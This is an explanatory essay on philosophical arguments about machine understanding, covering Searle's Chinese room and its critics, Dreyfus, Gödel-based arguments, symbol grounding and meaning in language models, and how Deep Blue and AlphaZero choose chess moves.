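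His critics object that an assumption people take for granted can be wrong, and that this one gives no guidance about unfamiliar cases. Searle argued that we can believe apes and dogs have mental states because nobody can make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to humans. Only the first reason might apply to extraterrestrials who spoke fluent English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it may be risky to offend them by withholding judgement until after a brain scan or a post-mortem.

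Searle could answer that a program explains a computer's behaviour without assuming that the computer understands anything, and that we have no such explanation for the visitors. But a complete account of someone's neurons might also explain every word she says without mentioning meanings, and nobody would conclude that she didn't understand. Searle would say that in her case the neurons cause the understanding. That may be true, but he accepts it because he already believes that people understand, so he can't use it to show that the computer is different.

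If understanding makes no difference to behaviour, no conversation can test for it, and it is hard to see how evolution could have favoured it. Philosophers discuss this second problem using zombies, imaginary creatures that act like people but feel nothing. Asking the machine doesn't settle the matter either. In 2024 ChatGPT answered "yes" when asked whether it understood English words. When asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it also answered "yes" and denied that it truly understood meaning. Developers can train a language model to give either answer, so neither is good evidence.

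### Whether the argument depends on unreliable intuitions

Many of these disputes rest on intuitions about whether something understands. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1980 that Searle's argument gets its force from these intuitions, and that evidence can and sometimes should override them. Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a term he coined while discussing it.

The critic Hauser suggests that the person in the room might understand Chinese without realising it, since people aren't always aware of what they know. He accuses Searle of moving too quickly from "it seems to me quite obvious" that he understands nothing to the conclusion that he really understands nothing. Hauser's suggestion is hard to believe, and not only because the person seems to himself not to understand. If someone passed in a note in Chinese warning him that the building was on fire, he would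 look up the right symbols, hand out a grateful reply and stay where he was. He would fail this ordinary practical test of understanding, even though his written answers pass.

The Churchlands made a more serious objection with a thought experiment about light. In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a sceptic waves a magnet in a dark room, which ought to produce such waves. The room stays dark, and the sceptic announces that Maxwell was wrong. The waves are there, but their frequency is far too low to be visible, because a hand moves back and forth only a few times a second and visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, because they thought it used the wrong kind of computation. But they objected that he drew a general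 conclusion about symbol processing because he couldn't see how it could produce understanding, just as the sceptic rejects Maxwell's theory because he can't see how a magnet could produce light.

Maxwell's theory has strong independent evidence, and it explains why waving a magnet doesn't light the room. No comparably supported theory explains how computation produces understanding. The luminous room analogy therefore gives no reason to believe strong AI, though it does give a reason to distrust intuitions about processes that run at very unfamiliar speeds or scales.

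Pinker thinks the main problem is speed. Searle has slowed the computation down until people no longer recognise it as understanding, he argues, just as the sceptic has slowed the waves down until they are no longer visible. Dennett went further and argued that speed is essential to intelligence. An animal that takes a week to work out that a predator is approaching will be killed before it finishes, however sophisticated its reasoning. So a fast computer could be intelligent even if a man who took years over each reply was not.

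Maudlin disagreed, holding that even extreme slowness does not rule out thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that meeting extraterrestrials who process information a thousand times faster than humans would not show that humans had never understood their own languages.

Dennett and Maudlin address partly different questions. Dennett's point is about performance, since a system that answers too late has failed at the task, and a real Chinese room would certainly do badly in conversation. Maudlin is discussing the processes inside the room, which could in principle be the same at any speed. If so, slowness explains why the room seems stupid to people, but speeding it up would not by itself make it understand.

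Some critics think the whole dispute is about the word "understand". Pinker holds that Searle is only exploring when English speakers are willing to use the word, and that nothing of scientific importance depends on this. Searle had accepted in 1980 that understanding comes in degrees and kinds and has borderline cases, but he said he needed only the clear cases, such as his grasp of English and his complete ignorance of Chinese.

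Herbert Simon, whose earlier claims about computers Searle had attacked, replied with the AI researcher Eisenstadt in 2002. They conceded that Searle had refuted the claim that any program which passes the Turing test must understand. They defended the weaker claim that a computer can be programmed to satisfy the ordinary criteria for understanding, and argued that three existing programs already did so. Schank had once said that SAM understood stories, but by 2015 he held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something". Simon and Schank had both built such programs, so knowing how the programs worked didn't settle whether to say that they understood.

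### Recipes, cakes and running programs

Searle's explanation of why the room doesn't understand was that programs have only syntax, and that syntax alone is not enough for semantics. Chalmers parodied this argument in 1996. In a form that matches Searle's, the parody goes:

1. Recipes are purely syntactic.
2. Cakes are crumbly.
3. Syntax alone is not enough for crumbliness.
4. Therefore, following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

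The premises seem true, but the conclusion is false. The mistake is to treat a recipe as the same thing as following it. A recipe is a text, and no text is crumbly, but baking is a physical process that can produce something crumbly. Dennett similarly noted that a program lying on a shelf can't add. When a computer runs the program, voltages cause other voltages to change, whether or not anybody thinks of them as symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could describe a toaster as a device that rewrites light squares as dark ones, yet there is no philosophical problem about how it makes toast.

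The argument from syntax therefore shows that a program on paper has no mind, which nobody had denied. To apply to running programs, it needs the further premise that running them adds nothing relevant to having a mind. Searle had argued for something like this in 1980, when he wrote that a program's formal features have no causal powers except to produce the next step when the machine is running. Any other powers belong to the particular machine, and the same program could run on another machine that lacks them, such as a set of water pipes.

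The cake also helps to test this answer. A cook who follows the method but uses sand instead of flour won't get a cake, and the recipe's list of ingredients rules out sand. A program has no such list, so Searle could say that it leaves out something essential, because understanding depends on the material, as crumbliness does. Functionalists would reply that understanding depends on how a system's parts affect one another, which a program does specify. The parody doesn't settle which of them is right, but it shows that Searle's three premises don't either, because they don't cover what happens when a program runs.

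If computers do have states with meaning, that meaning must come from causal relations. In one family of theories, a state gets its meaning from its connections with other states in the same system, so a state might represent kiwis because it is linked to the states for "bird" and "flightless". In another, it represents kiwis because it has the right causal connection to actual kiwis. Both allow a computer's states to have meaning without the computer being aware of it. Research on the internal workings of language models now bears on how far they have such states.

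Searle accepted neither family of theories. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when critics objected that the symbols in the room are real Chinese writing and so have meanings, he replied that this is only derived intentionality. By his standard, a state has meaning of its own only if it is of a kind that could be conscious. Dretske thought instead that a state has real content only if it has the right history, through natural selection or learning. He compared the states of most machines to counterfeit money, which may look perfect but comes from the wrong place. His theory seems to allow that an artificial system could have real content if it acquires its states by learning. A trained network might therefore meet Dretske's standard, unlike a hand-written program, but still fail Searle's.

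### What philosophers think

In October and November 2020, the PhilPapers survey asked philosophers around the world for their views on 100 questions, including whether the Chinese room understands. Of the 1,030 who answered that question, 67.1% accepted or leaned toward the view that it doesn't understand, 17.8% accepted or leaned toward the view that it does, and 14.9% gave some other answer. These figures are only a rough guide to opinion in the profession, because just 23% of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey. The organisers also required only a random sixth of participants to consider the Chinese room, and the others who answered chose to do so.

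A philosopher can also deny that the room understands but think that a different computer system could. The Churchlands were open to this for systems that work more like brains, and supporters of the robot reply believe it of computers with sensors and limbs. In the same survey, functionalism was the most popular of the listed theories of consciousness, with 33.0%. Asked which kinds of thing include some conscious members, 39.2% of respondents accepted or leaned toward including future AI systems, while 26.8% rejected the idea. Only 3.4% included the AI systems of the time, two years before ChatGPT came out.

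## Other arguments against machine understanding and the limits they predict

Searle's argument sets no limit on how well a machine can perform, so no achievement by a machine can count against it. Some other critics of AI have made predictions that can be checked against what machines have done since. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that digital computers could not handle ordinary language. In 2020 two computational linguists argued that a system trained only on text would fail to give useful advice in an unfamiliar emergency. An argument from Gödel's theorem also implies a limit, but one that is almost impossible to test. Other arguments are about meaning and, like Searle's, are compatible with excellent performance.

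### Dreyfus on skill and explicit rules

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared such claims with the results and found a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. A chess program that Simon had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus considered the field's clearest failure. He asked only how far programmers could get a digital computer to do simple things such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns, and set aside the question of whether a robot could be conscious.

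Dreyfus thought that these difficulties arose because human skill cannot be captured in explicit rules. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, jockey and past performance, but other facts could matter too, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent fight with the owner. A machine that checked every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that ignored some of them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. He argued that people avoid this problem by keeping such facts at the edge of their awareness without examining each one. Language raises a similar problem, since a word's meaning depends on its context, which in turn depends on the meanings of the words in it. A program that has to settle each word before the others will go in circles, whereas people can leave meanings vague until they need more precision.

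Dreyfus concluded that computers could do well at draughts and simple logic but would have only limited success at chess and Go. He considered ordinary language and the recognition of varied patterns "totally intractable" for digital computers, and thought progress there would require an entirely different kind of machine. He wrote that "the boundary is near" and recommended that people and computers work together in the meantime. He developed the argument in a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*.

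Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, where Dreyfus taught philosophy, arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt. The program beat Dreyfus easily, as Papert (1968) describes in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. A newsletter printed the game with a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. The phrase can fairly be read that way, but the paper as a whole did predict that chess programs would not improve much.

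Papert's more important criticism was that Dreyfus held machines to a standard that people don't meet. People betting on horses sometimes overlook a decisive fact, so the same weakness in a machine doesn't show that it is less intelligent than a person. Papert also accused him of assuming that if one method failed, every method would, and of ignoring what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. He pointed out that even if there is a limit, this doesn't help researchers unless they know where it is.

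Dreyfus was right that Simon was too optimistic, since no computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. He was also right that programs built from explicit facts and rules would struggle with common sense. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart in the late 1980s, cites the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had written a celebrated program that obeyed typed commands about toy blocks. Winograd later lost faith in extending such programs to everyday life.

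Dreyfus underestimated how far digital computers could go. In teaching slides also called *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) reviews the four areas in which Dreyfus saw stagnation (game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition) and claims that neural networks now outperform humans in all of them except problem solving. That claim is too broad, especially for translation, and recent results in mathematics have weakened the exception for problem solving. But language models, which run on digital computers, plainly handle ordinary language.

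Trained networks refute Dreyfus's prediction about digital computers but support his diagnosis, because engineers succeeded with language only after they stopped trying to write down rules for it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had already suggested that neural networks might show that people behave intelligently without a theory of the world. A child who plays with liquids and solids for several years may learn how typical cases behave without learning any principles of physics.

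Dreyfus wrongly assumed that a machine following explicit rules can't have a skill that has no explicit rules. A neural network does follow explicit rules, but they are about multiplying and adding, not about horses or grammar. Schüle describes how a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, compares every word in a passage with every other. Over many layers, it adjusts the numbers that represent all the words together, so it doesn't have to settle the meaning of any word first and avoids the circle that worried Dreyfus. Papert had made the related point in 1968 that a symbol can be definite for a program while the number it stands for remains open.

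Some philosophers think that Dreyfus's criticism still applies in another form. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that his objection to rules doesn't apply to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, but argues that such networks only calculate which words are relevant to one another, whereas people care about what is relevant. This may well be true, but a machine that calculates relevance correctly will give the same answers as one that cares. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) connects the criticism with performance by attributing language models' fluent false statements to their lack of involvement in the world. This implies that bigger models of the same kind will keep making such statements, but not that they will make more errors than people do.

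A network trained on examples has to generalise to similar cases, but new cases can resemble the examples in many different ways. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspected that a network would generalise as people do only if it also had human needs and emotions and a humanlike body. Language models have no body and still deal sensibly with a very wide range of new questions, so a body isn't necessary for most of what Dreyfus thought impossible. The brothers could still be right that a system without one will sometimes generalise in ways that no person would.

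### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that minds are not machines, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Gödel's theorem, published in 1931, is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Let F be any such system strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly if F does not prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which amounts to proving that G is false. F would then have proved both G and its negation. So if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves such a contradiction, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

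The argument against machines uses this result as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to a computer program, so that she can prove exactly the statements that some formal system F can prove.
2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove its statement G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. She can therefore establish something that F cannot, so her reasoning is not equivalent to F.
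5. The same applies to any other system, so her reasoning is not equivalent to any program.

The standard objection is to the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, and by assumption F describes everything she can prove, so she can't prove it either. She may feel certain that her reasoning is consistent, but she could be wrong, as the logician Gottlob Frege was about his own axioms, in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902.

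Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes and that what matters is what they could establish in principle. This makes it even harder to know what F is, because F now has to describe an ideal mathematician rather than a real one. People also have limits of a similar kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't show that Lucas is less intelligent than they are. Papert noted that neither computers nor humans can have a procedure that decides every question in standard logic.

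Unlike Searle, Penrose concluded that a computer could not even fully simulate what people do when they understand mathematics. In principle this is a claim about performance, but it is very hard to test. For a given program, someone would have to construct the statement G and then show that a person knew G was true and wasn't merely confident that the program was consistent. Most mathematicians are also not trying to prove statements of this sort. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect people to stay ahead in ordinary mathematical research, and recent results by AI systems in that area don't refute it.

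### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them, which he called the symbol grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) compares his version of the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary with no prior knowledge of the language. The learner looks up a word and finds other words she doesn't know. She can keep looking words up, but she will only find more Chinese. To learn what any of the words mean, she has to connect some of them to something outside the dictionary.

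The learner needs to connect only some of the symbols directly to the things they stand for. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description, and will then recognise the first one they see. Harnad proposed that a system could ground its basic symbols through the senses and define the rest in terms of them. The symbol grounding problem doesn't by itself imply that an ungrounded system will answer questions badly. After enough study, the learner might complete Chinese sentences correctly without knowing what any of them are about.

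The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller did predict a failure. In their 2020 thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, but it has never seen anything on land. Eventually it impersonates one of them. The impersonation succeeds in small talk, but then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks for help defending herself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would not be able to give useful advice, because it had never had access to the things the words refer to. They concluded that no system, however large, could learn meaning from text alone.

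Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. The octopus may fail because it has never seen a bear, or because it has overheard only two people, who presumably had little to say about bears, and the thought experiment does not separate these explanations. Language models have trained on a vast amount of text, including advice from people who have met bears. Most people who know what to do about a bear learned it from such advice, although they also know from experience what it is like to run away or pick up a stick. Defenders of the argument could still predict failure in situations unlike anything people have written about, which is more reasonable but covers far fewer tasks.

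Many systems are also no longer in the octopus's position, because some receive images and sound and others can act on a computer. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a system that deletes a file and then finds that the file can't be opened. This connects the word "delete" to its effects. They add that such feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, as Searle would have expected, and that they know of no test of whether it changes how the model represents words.

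### Whether a language model's words mean anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept that language models are fluent and informative but deny that the models' sentences mean anything. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she believes the animal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will take her to mean the cricket bat, which would make the sentence true. But most people would say that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that her intention helps determine what her words mean. They extend this to all words,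 since any string of letters could mean something different in another language. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal and that this concept explains why she uses the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing comparable happens in a language model. Developers train it to predict tokens, and the same type of network can be trained on brain scans or proteins, so nothing in it indicates that its numbers stand for words. They also claim that the model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true only of the initial list, before the network processes the context. Schüle explains that a transformer represents "play" differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play", so a model can distinguish the two kinds of bat when the context shows which is meant. Hattiangadi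 and Schoubye could reply that a difference between two lists of numbers is not an intention, but they would then need another reason to deny that the list plays the same role as Sita's concept.

Another argument against machine understanding is that if everyone had used the same English sentences with completely different meanings, a model would have learned exactly the same parameters. This is correct if the texts stay the same, but people choose what to write partly because of what the words mean. If "bear" had meant "teapot", for example, very few people would have written that bears are dangerous. The patterns in the text therefore carry some information about the world, even if they don't determine what each word refers to.

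Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that people can learn a lot from language models even if the models' sentences are meaningless, because readers supply the meaning. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like an English sentence, someone who saw it would automatically read it as one, though the ant had said nothing. Similarly, suppose a person asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. She assumes that "bat" refers to the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. She effectively pretends that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, and comes to believe something true.

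This explains how readers interpret the sentences but not why they are so often true. An ant's trail, read as a sentence, would almost never be true. The explanation must involve how developers train the models and the fact that people who knew about bats wrote much of the training text. Readers can then learn from a model much as they learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no intentions either. So the argument does not predict that a language model will fail at any task, and an answer that is meaningless in this sense could still be more accurate than a doctor's or a lawyer's.

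### Meaning from a community or from other concepts

Critics of these arguments have suggested two other ways a language model's words could have meaning. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that meaning could come from belonging to a language community. Suppose that Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it. She refers to Peano even though she has never met him and her only belief about him is wrong. Language models also get their words from people who used them with meanings, so perhaps their words refer in the same way.

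Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as the website did. The philosopher Saul Kripke had made this point with the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. When he calls the aardvark, he isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that the necessary intention may be very undemanding, and that nobody has clearly shown that language models lack it. Even if they are right, their reply supports only the view that a model's words refer, not that the model understands them, because Lucy's case shows that a speaker can refer to something while understanding almost nothing about it.

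The other suggestion is that meaning comes from the relations among concepts. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a version by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), who point out that nobody has directly perceived justice, a prime number or a quark. People understand these words largely through their connections with other words, and a language model can learn such connections from text. This kind of meaning is closer to functional understanding, because the connections support inferences. For instance, someone who knows what "and" means can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet".

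The objection is that the same pattern of relations can fit very different things, as in Searle's example of the chess moves and the stock-market predictions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example is a simple electronic circuit that produces a high voltage only if both inputs are high. It follows the pattern of "and", but nobody would say it expresses a thought. The objection is strong for a pattern as simple as "and", but a larger network of relations fits fewer things.

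Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a small grid written out as text. GPT-3 then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. The model had apparently learned how directions relate to one another, and a few examples were enough to connect the whole set to a particular grid. The experiment resembles Harnad's zebra example, except that the grid was itself made of symbols.

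Other results suggest that this structure is less reliable than a person's. van Duijn and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple code. It decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure was the same. People are also better at reading what they expect to see, but the difference is much larger than one would expect from a person who understood the code. Newer models that work through intermediate steps do much better, though their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is.

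## How a chess computer wins without knowing chess

In 1965 Dreyfus expected computers to have only limited success at chess. On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Its designers have described how it chose its moves, so anyone can check which steps, if any, required understanding chess.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue followed a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949, as its chip designer Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. The machine lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. Chess has far too many positions for it to follow every line to the end of the game, where it would only have to score wins as +1, draws as 0 and losses as −1. It therefore stops at a certain depth and gives each position there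 an estimated score, roughly the number of pawns by which it is ahead. It then carries these scores back to the present position.

Suppose that the machine can play A or B, and that the opponent has two possible replies to each:

| Machine's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other | Reply the opponent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −5 | −5 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The opponent wants the machine's score to be as low as possible, so A is worth −5, B is worth 0, and the machine picks B. In symbols, max(min(+3, −5), min(+1, 0)) = max(−5, 0) = 0. Move A could lead to the best result in the table, but only if the opponent blunders. A deeper search repeats this procedure, called minimax, level by level, taking the highest score on the machine's turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

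The machine can often skip some of this work. If it has already found that B is worth 0, and then finds that one reply to A leads to −5, it doesn't need to score the other reply, because A is already worse. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets a program search about twice as deep if it considers the best moves first. Deep Blue also followed captures and some other forcing moves beyond the usual depth, to avoid stopping in the middle of an exchange. Otherwise, it could rate a position highly because its queen had just taken a pawn, even though the opponent could take the queen on the next move.

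Deep Blue's 480 purpose-built chips together examined about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two a second. Deep Blue could examine nearly 40 billion positions in the roughly three minutes it had for each move. Even so, it normally looked only about 12 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), and about 40 plies in lines where most moves were forced. Looking four plies further multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand, so a machine a thousand times faster would have seen only two more moves for each side.

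The search had to stop somewhere, so a lot depended on how positions were scored. Searle reported that IBM claimed to use about 8,000 factors and was very secretive about the details. But Hsu's article, which came out the same spring, lists many of them, including pawn structure, trapped pieces and the safety of the king. Before the king castled, for example, the chip calculated how safe it would be on each side of the board and in the centre, then weighted the three results by how easy it was to castle. According to slides from the Hot Chips conference, the designers wanted to include every scoring term they could find in chess books.

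The engineers also needed chess knowledge that was not in the books. Hsu explains that a chess computer optimises exactly what its programmers tell it to, and because "computers have no common sense", it sometimes makes moves that no person would. The engineers dealt with this by adding more chess knowledge.

None of these steps requires any awareness of chess. But it is less clear that Deep Blue played world-class chess without understanding it in the functional sense. It kept track of where the pieces were, worked out what would happen if they moved, and did this correctly in positions nobody had ever seen. It was much more like the program EQUATION, which uses a formula for falling objects, than like the table of recorded observations. Deep Blue had at least a limited functional understanding of chess, though it presumably lacked conscious understanding.

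### Searle's chess room

Searle discussed Deep Blue in a 1999 review of Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil had suggested that Deep Blue was thinking, perhaps even more than Kasparov was. Searle answered with a variation on the Chinese room, in which the symbols represent positions on a chessboard and the man inside doesn't know how to play chess, or even that he is playing a game. If the rule book is good enough, he wins games, and the people outside conclude that he is a good chess player.

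Like the Chinese room, this is possible only in principle. Hsu estimates that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the chess chip's work on one position. A man who carried out one instruction a second could spend 11 hours on a single position. At that rate, the 40 billion positions that Deep Blue examined before a move would take him about 50 million years.

Searle contrasted the man with Kasparov, who was consciously studying the board, planning his strategy and no doubt thinking about earlier matches. He argued that nothing remotely like this happened inside Deep Blue. As in his 1990 letter to the same magazine, he did not dispute what computers might achieve, but said it was irrelevant to human consciousness and cognition. He accepted that people could call the machine more intelligent than Kasparov at chess if they meant that it produced better results. He thought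 this was a metaphor, and that the machine literally had no intelligence.

The systems reply also applies to the chess room, but the dispute over it doesn't affect questions about performance, because both sides agree that the room wins.

Searle also claimed that the real contest was between Kasparov and "a team of engineers and programmers", which is partly right. In their first match, in 1996, Deep Blue and Kasparov were level after four games, but Kasparov then identified the machine's weaknesses and easily won the last two. For the 1997 rematch, the engineers put more chess knowledge on the chips and made it possible to adjust how much each feature of a position counted. They made such adjustments between games, which the machine could not have done by itself.

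The engineers could not have beaten Kasparov by themselves. Hsu wrote that he didn't need to play chess well to design the chips. Some grandmasters helped supply Deep Blue's knowledge of chess, yet a smaller version of the machine, Deep Blue Jr., outscored them by more than three to one. Searle's claim is reasonable if it is about who deserves the credit, but misleading if it suggests that the team already had the ability that the machine displayed.

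### A program that taught itself to score positions

Searle's claim is harder to apply to AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. Its developers did not program it with the knowledge that a queen is worth more than a pawn or that an exposed king is in danger. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned by playing against itself.

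AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a position and produces two things. One is a probability for each possible move, p, which indicates how promising the move looks. The other is a single number, v, which predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parameters are random at first, so both are worthless. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The program searches ahead from the current position, 800 times for each move. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried. The share of the search that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π.
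2. It picks a move using these new probabilities, and continues in the same way for both sides until the game ends. The rules of chess then determine the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
3. It adjusts the network's parameters slightly, so that v gets closer to z and p gets closer to π.
4. It plays more games with the adjusted network.

Suppose that early in training the network predicts a draw (v = 0) for a player who has lost their queen, and the player goes on to lose (z = −1). The error is (z − v)² = 1. If the adjustment changes the prediction to −0.2, the error falls to 0.64. After many such games, the network predicts that players without a queen usually lose, though nobody has given it a value for the queen. The full quantity that training reduces is

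l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The middle term is large if the network gave low probabilities to moves that the search favoured, and the last term discourages very large parameters, θ. The network improves because a search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Once the network has learned to guess those moves, the next search starts from better guesses.

AlphaZero also averages the scores of the positions that follow a move, instead of assuming the worst one as Deep Blue does. In the earlier example, a plain average would be −1 for A and +0.5 for B, so AlphaZero would still choose B. In practice, the search spends more time on the opponent's better replies, so these count for more in the average. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax can pass a single large error back to the choice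 of move.

According to the preprint, AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in about nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors. The published version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program far stronger than any person. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined only 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, but it was better at selecting which moves to examine.

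### How much credit the engineers deserve

AlphaZero's engineers designed its network, search and training procedure, and supplied the computers. They gave the program the rules of chess, a way of representing the board and the moves as grids, the typical number of legal moves, and a limit on the length of games. They also decided that it should try to win. But they gave it no openings, no values for the pieces and no examples of human play.

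AlphaZero nevertheless rediscovered many things that people already knew about chess, including the most common human openings, which it played often. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could work out familiar features of a position, such as a passed pawn, from the numbers inside the network. They could do this for many human concepts, often more accurately than from the network's input, which suggests that the network was computing something relevant. They also found that early in training the network's predictions depended mainly on which pieces each side had, and that king safety became important only later. McGrath and colleagues warn that the correlations they found between the network's numbers and human concepts don't prove that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves.

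Other parts of its play seem to be new. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. The researchers extracted some unfamiliar concepts from the network and tested whether four of the world's top grandmasters could understand and apply them after studying positions that illustrated them. If grandmasters can learn chess ideas from AlphaZero, those ideas probably didn't come from its engineers.

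Deep Blue's engineers supplied much of its knowledge of chess, while AlphaZero's engineers supplied a way of acquiring it. Searle could correctly reply that everything else followed from the learning procedure the engineers built. But they didn't thereby play AlphaZero's games, just as a teacher who designs an excellent training programme doesn't play her student's games. Learning does not affect Searle's conclusion about understanding, since the man in the chess room could carry out the training by hand too.

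### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett called this kind of ability "competence without comprehension". In *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that Charles Darwin and Alan Turing had both discovered it. As Dennett (2009) recounts in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, a critic complained in 1868 that Darwin's theory allowed something to make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how. Dennett thought this was exactly right, because natural selection designs wings and eyes without understanding anything. Turing similarly discovered that a machine could calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

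Searle could agree with this much, but he and Dennett differed about where comprehension comes from. Dennett thought that it is an effect of having many competences. In a talk for Big Think, he said that people usually think of comprehension as the source of competence instead, which is why they send their children to university to acquire it. On his view, a system with enough of the right abilities would understand, while Searle thought that no number of abilities would be enough if they all came from running a program.

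AlphaZero fits Dennett's comparison with evolution better than Deep Blue does, because it acquired its judgement by trial and error, whereas Deep Blue got much of its judgement from people who understood chess. AlphaZero shows that a system can become highly competent without anyone giving it comprehension first, but both philosophers accepted that, and AlphaZero has only one competence, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. The same method works for Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each game needs a separately trained network. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

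In a 2014 letter to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Luciano Floridi replied to Searle's review of his book *The 4th Revolution*. Floridi agreed with Searle that computers cannot think, but considered it more urgent to ask what their surroundings enable them to do. He described present-day technologies as ordinary artifacts that outperform people in more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". He thought that they succeed largely because people have adapted the world to suit them. A supermarket checkout, for instance, doesn't have to recognise a tin of beans, because manufacturers print a barcode on it. Searle's published reply criticised Floridi's views about information and Turing but did not dispute that machines without understanding outperform people.

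The toaster is a poor comparison for AlphaZero, which improves with practice. But Floridi's explanation fits chess very well, because chess suited computers without anyone having to adapt it.

### Why chess is a special case

Chess computers can beat the best human players, who rely on years of study and conscious thought, even though no step in the computers' method depends on being conscious. Searle admitted that he could not prove that a computer isn't conscious, any more than he could prove it of his chair. But an explanation of how Deep Blue or AlphaZero wins need not mention consciousness, so nobody can assume that other difficult tasks require it just because people do them consciously.

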